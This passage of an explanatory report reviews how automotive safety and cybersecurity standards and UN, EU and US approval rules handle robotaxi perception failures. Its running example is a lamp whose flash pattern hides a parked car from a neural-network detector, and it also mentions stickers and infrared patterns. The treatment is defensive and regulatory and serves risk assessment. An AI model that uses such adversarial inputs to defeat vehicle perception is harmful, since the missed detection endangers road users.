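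This arrangement can also fail more subtly. Suppose the SOTIF team reports at the final meeting that it has fixed the flare problem and verified the fix, so the security team lowers the lamp's feasibility rating from high to low. Everyone attended and all the documents agree, but the SOTIF team tested the fix only with police beacons. It also needed to tell the security team which lights the engineers used, who chose them and whether that person knew how the new detector worked.

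Skoglund and colleagues worked from the 2019 SOTIF specification and a late draft of the security standard. They have not tested whether the chart helps, but they suggest comparing it with two alternatives, doing only what the standards require and merging the processes completely. They also discuss a looser method by Martinez and colleagues, in which engineers meet whenever an analysis shows that safety and security measures interfere. This method might suit a company that changes its software every few weeks, though an outside assessor would find it harder to check.

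They firmly maintain that if safety and security have separate assessors, neither assessor can establish that the company handled the connection between safety and security.

### Analysing accidents and attacks together

Other methods bring the two kinds of cause together earlier, during the analysis. One example from Czekster's survey is SAHARA (security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment), which dates from 2015. Security engineers use the STRIDE checklist to list threats, then rate each by the resources and know-how it requires and by how critical its effects are. They pass any threat that could violate a safety goal to the safety engineers, who add it to their hazard analysis at the start of development.

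The lamp should qualify easily if the engineers don't overlook it when they work through STRIDE. But SAHARA moves information mainly from security to safety. If the SOTIF team discovered the police-beacon problem first, it would have no obvious way within SAHARA to warn the security team. SAHARA's original worked example was a battery management system, so it did not involve deceiving a camera.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead starts from an unsafe action and works back to its causes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way of modelling controllers, sensors, people and surroundings to find unsafe control actions. On the dark street, the unsafe action is "the planner does not command braking while a stationary vehicle is in the lane". Engineers then ask how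 this could happen. The planner may have wrong information about the lane because a beacon hid the car, or because someone put a lamp there to hide it. Both causes lead to the same unsafe action, and engineers can derive one constraint from it, such as "the vehicle must not continue at full speed when its sensors disagree about the lane".

An annex to ISO 21448 includes STPA as a way to find triggering conditions. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applied STPA to an autonomous vehicle to see whether it suits that purpose at the concept stage. Young and Leveson had extended STPA to security in 2014. If the safety and security teams both used it, they would share the control diagram and the list of unsafe actions. STPA doesn't rate how likely or feasible the causes are, so each team would still have to rate them afterwards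 by its own method.

Schwarzl and colleagues applied joint analysis and design methods to a real vehicle, a mobile test platform called SPIDER, and reported first results. They were concerned with attacks through internal and external electrical interfaces, especially as vehicles receive frequent updates. The trial supports the claim that safety and security engineers can work together on a vehicle, but it provides little evidence about attacks that use light to disrupt perception.

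Bloomfield and colleagues got closer to the lamp with their golf cart. They used a hazard and operability study (Hazop), in which a team takes each flow of data in a design and applies guide words such as "no action" to imagine what could go wrong. In the security-informed version, security specialists join the team and add malicious causes to the list. For the flow from the camera to the object detector, one entry looked like this:

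| Deviation | Causes | Hazard | Existing mitigations | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image from camera | Hardware failure; tampering with the lens | The cart stops for no reason | Cross-check with lidar; checks before the test | Diagnostics for the camera feed and for image quality |

One row covers camera failures caused by either a fault or an attack, so neither cause can be overlooked between departments. The lamp attack would need a separate row because it leaves the camera feed running and causes the vehicle to keep driving. An image-quality check might detect the flare, or it might accept an image that is sharp but missing the car. The team assumed that attackers have expert knowledge of the vehicle, because anyone can buy a car and experiment on it. A robotaxi is harder to buy, but an attacker can still watch how it behaves on the street.

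In this study, Bloomfield and colleagues carried out only the preliminary risk analysis on the cart, a research vehicle not built to automotive standards. That analysis is one of seven steps in the risk assessment that goes with PAS 11281, a British code of practice on how security affects vehicle safety. An earlier step is to look for conflicts between safety requirements and security policies, and later steps are to develop specific attack scenarios. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the industry to find the full code challenging.

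### The 2026 assessment of neural-network limitations

The risk assessment that Pavlitska and colleagues published in April 2026 combines the TARA with the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) from ISO 26262 and applies them to camera perception at Levels 3 and 4. The engineers start with one shared description of the item, which takes in camera images and sends the planner a list of objects or a labelled image. They then carry out the two analyses in parallel. The HARA rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability and produces safety goals, while the TARA produces risk treatment decisions. Finally, the engineers compare the two sets of goals.

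They did this for five limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation, high demand for computing power, decisions that are hard to explain, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. Poor generalisation fits the dark street well. The safety problem is that the vehicle meets conditions unlike its training data, misses an object and crashes, while the security problem is that an attacker shows it something it has never seen. The police beacon and the lamp could be entered as a pair.

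In the same comparison, Pavlitska and colleagues judge that implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, matter relatively little for safety but more for security, because an attacker could provoke them on purpose. A company that ranked its problems by safety alone would therefore give them low priority.

The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) by Pavlitska and colleagues also covers crafted adversarial inputs, and one of its safety goals mentions manipulation of the environment. This makes the lamp hard to overlook, but engineers must then give it an exposure rating, which makes little sense for a deliberate attack. HARA was also designed for faults. Pavlitska and colleagues chose it because the standards require it and set out its structure, but a SOTIF analysis would have suited the police beacon better.

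Their remedies for poor generalisation include more varied training data, which addresses the beacon well but the lamp only partly. Listing both problems in the same table can encourage people to give them the same solution. The exercise used a general description of a perception module, so it demonstrates the method but provides no evidence about any vehicle.

### ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600

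ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 don't explicitly mention neural networks, so readers might look to newer documents on AI and automated driving to settle who deals with light-based attacks. Of these, ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, addresses the detector most directly. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that it supplements the two older standards when an AI model contributes to the risk of a safety-critical function. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive safety requirements for the model, link each one to requirements for its data, and monitor the system in use. They must approve any modified system again before release.

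Linking detection requirements to data requirements would help with police beacons, because a requirement to detect cars beside flashing lights would lead to a requirement for night images of such scenes. Pavlitska and colleagues regard ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on machine-learning risks and mention robustness testing and redundancy among the measures it recommends.

"Robustness" can mean very different things, though. Abbaspour and colleagues' own example is software that decides whether a car is on a road where its driver may let go of the wheel. The software must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when GPS is off by up to five metres, the camera image is noisy, or there is light to moderate rain or fog. The example doesn't consider an attacker, who could forge a GPS signal that is off by more than five metres. Similarly, a detector could meet this type of requirement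 for flare without anyone having looked for a harmful flash pattern.

ISO/TS 5083 has a wider subject, the development and validation of safe automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. Alagarswamy and colleagues, describing a draft, add that it covers the effect of using AI in these systems. Skoglund and colleagues report that ISO planned it as an expansion of ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on both safety and cybersecurity that refers engineers to the same three standards as the unified chart. Neither account mentions a specific rule for adversarial inputs, so following ISO/TS 5083 may not settle which team is responsible for the lamp.

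UL 4600 addresses the problem more directly: according to Pavlitska and colleagues, it explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerability as a challenge and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. Its definitions, as Koopman and Widen reproduce them, also fit the lamp case better than ISO's. They define risk in terms of loss events in general, without reference to malfunctions or functional insufficiencies, so a collision beside a hostile lamp clearly counts.

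UL 4600 also requires indicators of safety performance and feedback from vehicles in service, which would give a company a process for handling reports of late braking. But whoever writes the safety case has to define what "safe" means in it. A manufacturer could acknowledge adversarial inputs, set an undemanding criterion and argue carefully that its system meets that criterion.

### Changing the definition of safety

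Koopman and Widen think the definitions of safety and risk need to change. At present, safety mostly means that risk is low enough. They propose that a vehicle is acceptably safe if it meets all its safety constraints, including an upper limit on total risk. Another constraint might limit the risk to a particular group, such as emergency workers. Their definition of risk covers patterns of losses as well as single losses, and a serious enough consequence can count regardless of its probability.

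The paper doesn't deal with malicious acts. It mentions security only at the end, where it says people should consider how the definitions of safety and cybersecurity relate, especially where a security failure can compromise safety. Still, it notes that blame does not affect whether a loss has occurred, so a crash beside a lamp would count as a loss however the lamp got there. An American military standard in the paper's appendix defines a mishap as something that results in unintentional death, injury or damage, but the paper's own definition of loss isn't limited to unintentional harm.

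A constraint could capture what an average rate hides about the lamp. For example, a city might require that no single person with ordinary equipment can make robotaxis fail repeatedly on the same street. The invented fleet that failed four times in ten evenings with pattern X would violate this constraint but still meet its acceptance criterion.

Such a rule would still require people to search for pattern X. It could also start long arguments about whose constraints count, because the proposal covers anyone who might suffer a loss. Koopman and Widen present their definitions as a starting point for discussion, but there has been little discussion of attacks so far.

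### An illustrative assurance case for the dark street

Two teams with a shared interface seem the best choice for the lamp, mainly because safety and security both depend on how the vehicle reacts to light, but only security involves searching for a worse light. The case below illustrates how the teams could make a joint assurance argument. No manufacturer or standard has adopted it.

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
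|---|---|---|
| Top claim | On city streets at night, at up to 50 km/h, there is no unreasonable risk that light makes the robotaxi fail to brake for a stationary vehicle, whether the light is accidental or deliberate | Both branches below |
| Accidental light | Failures beside lights in ordinary traffic stay within the acceptance criterion, and police officers and other roadside workers face no unreasonable risk | Counts of encounters; hours in traffic; search for unknown triggering conditions |
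| Deliberate light | An attacker who knows the defences needs at least 20 points of effort on the TARA scale, and the company can detect and stop repeated attacks | TARA; search by experts for the worst light, with a record of their effort; rehearsal of the response |
| Shared by both branches | The vehicle stops in time for every light in a joint catalogue, and the fixes have not caused new hazards | Track tests; braking simulation; tests for false braking |

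The branch covering deliberate failures can draw on the cybersecurity case that Marques and colleagues describe as part of ISO/SAE 21434, so the security team needn't write its argument twice. For each light, the joint catalogue records its pattern, brightness and position, who chose it, and which version of the detector, if any, that person was trying to defeat. An assessor can then tell a police beacon from a pattern that an expert spent three months looking for.

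Shared evidence can introduce the same error into both branches, for example if the simulator models better brakes than the vehicle has. One assessor, or two working together, should therefore check the shared evidence with particular care and reject the top claim if either branch fails.

The case also needs a rule for reports from the road:

1. Every report of late or missed braking near an unusual light gets one case number and goes to both teams within a working day. Nobody has to establish a motive first.
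2. The SOTIF team looks for the triggering condition. The security team looks for signs of interference, such as a lamp that has disappeared by the next day.
3. Neither team can close the case alone. Each writes down its reason, and "belongs to the other team" is not a reason.
4. Any fix goes to both teams with a list of the lights used to test it. The security team keeps the old feasibility rating until someone has tried to defeat the new version.

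The same rule should apply to findings from the test track. The finding about the tester's double flash, for example, should stay open until both teams have dealt with it.

Suppose two robotaxis fail to brake on the same street in the same week. The invented fleet of 1,000 vehicles had about 1.8 accidental failures a year, or 0.035 a week. If these occur independently, the chance of two or more in a given week is about 0.035²/2, or roughly 1 in 1,600, and the chance of both being on the same street is much smaller. That is unlikely enough to justify sending someone to inspect the street, and perhaps keeping the fleet off it in the meantime. A new light on the street would also make the failures cluster, so the cluster doesn't prove an attack.

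In this case the investigator finds a strobing sign that a shop put up on Monday. The SOTIF team adds the sign to its analysis and starts on a fix. The security team also has work to do, because anyone can buy the sign and its flash pattern gives attackers a strong starting point.

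## What vehicle approval rules require

The rules for putting a vehicle on the road determine whether a manufacturer must show the joint assurance case for the dark street to anyone outside the company. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer needs type approval, in which a public authority examines one design and, if satisfied, approves every vehicle of that type. The authority can leave much of the checking to a technical service, an outside organisation that reads the documents and runs tests.

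### Regulation No. 155: approving the company, then the vehicle

UN Regulation No. 155 is the natural starting point because it deals with attacks. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit (an onboard computer), so it covers robotaxis.

Approval has two stages. The authority first assesses the company's cybersecurity management system, the processes and responsibilities for finding and treating security risks. The system must cover development, production and the years until the last vehicle of the type is no longer in use. If it does, the company receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The company then applies for approval of a particular vehicle type and submits its risk assessment, mitigations and security test results.

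UNECE requires the risk assessment to be "exhaustive". The assessment must consider every threat in an annex and "any other relevant risk", and an authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered all the risks in the annex. The vehicles must also help the manufacturer detect attacks and must record data for investigating them.

The authority checks the documents and then tests a vehicle to see whether it has the documented measures. It tests a sample, chosen mainly from the risks that the assessment rates as high, so the manufacturer's own ratings strongly influence what is tested. If an engineer calls the lamp a physical attack and gives it a risk value of 2, the authority has little reason to pick it, whereas a value of 5 would make it an obvious choice.

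The manufacturer's duties continue after approval. At least once a year, it must report what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that its mitigations still work. If someone published a lamp flash pattern that hides cars from detectors, the manufacturer would need to review its risk assessment and tell the authority, provided the lamp counts as a threat under the Regulation. The authority can demand a remedy, and can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate if the response is inadequate.

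UNECE expects assessors to know about automotive risk assessment. A footnote gives the 2019 SOTIF specification, ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples. An assessor should therefore recognise a functional insufficiency in a security file, though the footnote doesn't require the manufacturer to do a SOTIF analysis.

### A magnet on the gearbox

The threat annex has about 30 headings, mostly on servers, messages, software updates and data. It doesn't mention cameras, light, road signs or objects left beside the road. Four of its examples are fairly similar to the lamp case. The last column of the table is an assessment of how well each example fits that case, and isn't part of the annex.

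| Example in the annex | Mitigation in the annex | Fit with the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated messages, including satellite navigation signals | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | Poor, because light from a lamp carries no message |
| Interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" | Security controls on systems with remote access | Doubtful, because the heading concerns connectivity |
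| Blocking or tampering with data to get around a monitoring system | Access control; comparing data from different sources | The comparison would help, but the threat is a different one |
| Manipulating the information that a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Good for the threat, poor for the mitigation |

The last row is the important one. UNECE gives the example of a person using a magnet to tamper with a Hall effect sensor, which responds to magnetic fields, connected to the gearbox. The magnet causes a false reading, much as the lamp does with a camera, even though the sensor works perfectly and nobody has broken into the vehicle's network.

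The magnet example seems to cover the lamp too, because it concerns the information a sensor collects, which the lamp changes. It would also be odd if the row's application depended on how far away the attacker stood. A manufacturer could still object that the magnet sits on the vehicle, while the lamp stands on the pavement. The row comes under the heading "Physical manipulation of systems can enable an attack", and a person who never touches the robotaxi arguably manipulates no system.

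The annex's mitigation does not work against the lamp, because the attack involves no access that anyone could prevent. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, UNECE requires the manufacturer to find another appropriate one. Here, that could be confirmation by radar or a retrained detector. The measure must be "proportionate", but the Regulation sets no numerical threshold for its effectiveness.

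Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk". The Regulation defines risk as "the potential that a given threat will exploit vulnerabilities of a vehicle" and so cause harm. This definition doesn't contain the word "cyber", and the lamp fits it. A manufacturer could still cite the Regulation's narrower definition of cybersecurity, but given the magnet, a risk assessment that omits the lamp is hard to defend, much harder than one that includes it and rates it low.

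The annex may change. In the minutes of its September 2026 meeting, a UN working group on cybersecurity and software updates invited participants to consider a general refresh of the annex, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises papers from UN vehicle regulation. The idea came up under an item on remote operation of automated vehicles. The summary doesn't mention sensors, so a refresh might not add the lamp unless somebody proposes it.

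### Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that also adopted Regulation No. 155, voted for the first international rules on driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It adopted two texts because it works under two treaties. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that lets each country decide how to bring the rules into its own law.

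After the vote, the United Nations (2026) sent the text of Regulation No. 185 to the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the Regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, likely at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It won't bind a country that objects or gives notice that it won't apply the rules from that date.

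In the meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the two drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on what the manufacturer does and documents. An official test with a lamp beside a parked car would not fit that approach. The manufacturer instead has four main duties:

- It runs a safety management system, the safety counterpart of the cybersecurity management system. UN News (2026) describes audits of this system and says that it must cover the ADS's full life cycle.
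- It tests the ADS in simulation, on a track and in real traffic, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), and shows that its simulator and other test environments are credible.
- It submits a safety case to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports of the January 2026 draft.
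- It monitors vehicles in service and reports "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities. Each vehicle carries a recorder for data relevant to safety.

The official summaries and meeting reports don't mention malicious acts or attacks through the vehicle's surroundings, but they are short, and the full text could still contain a clause on the subject. The text does appear to cover cybersecurity, because the UN cybersecurity group put a review of the "cyber and software requirements in the ADS Regulation" on its agenda. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists draft provisions that the United Kingdom had submitted in October 2025. AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, writes in its blog post *The UN GTR for ADS* that the rules treat cybersecurity as a duty over the whole life cycle and stay consistent with Regulation No. 155. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, but if it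 is right, most of the evidence about attackers will stay in the Regulation No. 155 file.

### The competent and careful driver

The new rules might still cover the lamp because they require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Guidance under discussion in July 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), treats this driver as a general concept, and each manufacturer would be expected to explain how it applies the concept.

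A careful driver who approaches a parked car beside a flashing light will nearly always see the car and slow down. A robotaxi that hits the car has done worse than that driver, even if the light belongs to an attacker. The robotaxi compares worst when the attack uses invisible infrared patterns, because a human driver reads the stop sign correctly and may not know that an attack is under way. But if an attacker's lamp is bright enough to dazzle people too, the careful driver might also hit the car.

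This argument depends on how the manufacturer makes the comparison. If it compares collisions per million kilometres in ordinary traffic, the lamp barely affects the average, just as pattern X barely affected it in the invented fleet. If it compares the robotaxi with a careful driver in a series of difficult scenes, somebody has to decide whether to include the lamp. The drafters expect the ADS to cope with nominal, critical and failure situations, and flare from a police beacon would presumably be a critical one. The authority could reasonably ask about a lamp that an attacker has chosen, but nothing in the summaries obliges it to.

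Authorities may also find some of the requirements hard to check. In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirements. The separate guidance and interpretation document should help. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes a table that sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples. The drafters discussed nearly 60 change requests at a meeting in Brussels in July 2026 and aim to have the document adopted in March 2027.

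### Reporting an attack with light

Part of that guidance deals with the cybersecurity incidents that a manufacturer must report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to change the description of such incidents. The proposal would replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" (electronic control unit) and delete "ADS control channel manipulated". Reports would also have to align with Regulation No. 155 in countries that apply it.

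The first change is an improvement for the lamp case. Under the old wording, a manufacturer could truthfully answer that nobody had compromised anything, since the computer worked as designed. Now identifying a threat is enough, so a report could come before any crash. But a report still depends on the manufacturer accepting that a flashing light is a cybersecurity threat to the computer that runs the detector, so the argument about Regulation No. 155 also applies to the reporting rules.

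A crash beside the lamp should still be reported to the authority as a safety occurrence, regardless of anyone's motive. However, the report need not include details a security analyst would want, such as the exact flash pattern or whether the light was gone by the next morning. A near miss is more likely to go unreported, especially if the vehicle braked late but stopped in time.

The group that will revise the new rules has "SOTIF and competent and careful driver assessments" on the agenda for its first session, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The agenda doesn't show whether the item covers hostile conditions. The group's proposed mandate runs to January 2029. Its list of possible work doesn't include cybersecurity, but it does include how an ADS should deal with priority vehicles and "road safety agents", so the group could discuss the police car quite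 soon.

The group will also discuss end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Japan has warned that such systems make it difficult to find the root cause of an accident. This matters for attacks like the one on the dark street. If the system has separate modules, an investigator can see that the parked car dropped out of the list of objects when the light came on. An end-to-end system may have no such list, which would make it harder to connect the missed car with the lamp.

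### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

The EU already has its own rules for approving driverless vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They apply to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and to automated valet parking. A mapped part of a city served by robotaxis counts as a predefined area.

The manufacturer has to show "operational safety", which resembles SOTIF. The 2022 text defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies such as missed detections, from disturbances such as fog, shadows and sunlight, or from reasonably foreseeable misuse and errors by occupants and other road users. Unlike ISO 21448, the definition does not exclude cybersecurity threats or deliberate actions. Failing to detect a car beside a lamp is a missed detection without a system fault,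 so the definition as worded covers this weakness whatever the lamp's purpose.

The lamp's rarity also does not exempt manufacturers from considering it, at least in principle. The European Commission requires them to consider critical scenarios, which include unexpected conditions with "an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". Its examples of environmental conditions are heavy rain and low sunlight that glares into cameras. Flare from a lamp at night closely resembles that glare.

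However, a risk is defined as unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A manufacturer can comfortably meet this standard with a detector that fails badly under one flash pattern. An authority could argue that "comparable situations" means a human driver on the same street beside the same lamp, but the word "overall" makes this argument hard to win.

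In its application to the approval authority, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks, sets out its acceptance criteria, explains how it chose the nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and describes what keeps the vehicle safe under disturbances and outside its ODD. It must also describe protection against simple unauthorised activation or operation, which covers interference with the controls but not with the lighting. The manufacturer provides the wider security evidence under Regulation No. 155, which EU law makes compulsory for new vehicles. The EU has since amended the 2022 rules, so a manufacturer applying now would need to check these definitions against the current consolidated version, dated 24 March 2026.

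### The AI Act and the recommendations of 2021

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has the most explicit wording on the subject. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples. A light pattern computed to hide a parked car would be one such example.

The AI Act's duty on adversarial examples, in Article 15, doesn't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Article 2 exempts products from most of the Act if they are covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's two main vehicle approval laws, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144. Instead, Article 109 amends Regulation 2019/2144 so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in automated vehicles. The Commission used the same power to adopt its 2022 rules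 on driverless vehicles, so a later amendment to those rules could include the duty. Until one does, an authority can't refuse approval because a detector falls short of Article 15. The Commission could also adopt a weaker duty, since it only has to take the Act's requirements into account.

In 2021, before the EU wrote either text, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, published a joint report on the security of AI in automated driving. Their examples included stickers on a stop sign and extra paint on the road, both of which are attacks made by altering the vehicle's surroundings. They recommended systematic validation of models and data, security policies for AI along the whole supply chain, and teams able to respond to attacks on AI components.

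Later regulatory work concerns processes more than tests. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to the UN's vehicle regulators an "AI management system", alongside the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover data, model development, validation and monitoring, and would align with ISO 21448 among other standards. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs lists as an advantage that regulators would not need AI test procedures for particular products. This approach may well suit software that changes every few weeks, but a well-run process can still omit the three-month search for a harmful pattern if nobody requires one.

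### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards rather than applying for approval, so no approval authority receives evidence about the lamp before sale. NHTSA has been studying how 81 of those standards apply to unconventional designs (NHTSA, *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment*, 2025). The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement, and in January 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global regulation, including possible conflicts with federal standards and effects on innovation. A member is expected to begin adopting such a regulation into national law but can decline by giving written notice of its reason (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The proposed chapters include safety cases, safety management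 systems and encounters with emergency responders, but none has cybersecurity in its title. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. Companies must report certain incidents involving ADS and Level 2 systems, so NHTSA could learn of a crash beside a lamp after someone has been hurt. In 2026 it asked for approval to continue collecting these reports for three years in a streamlined form.
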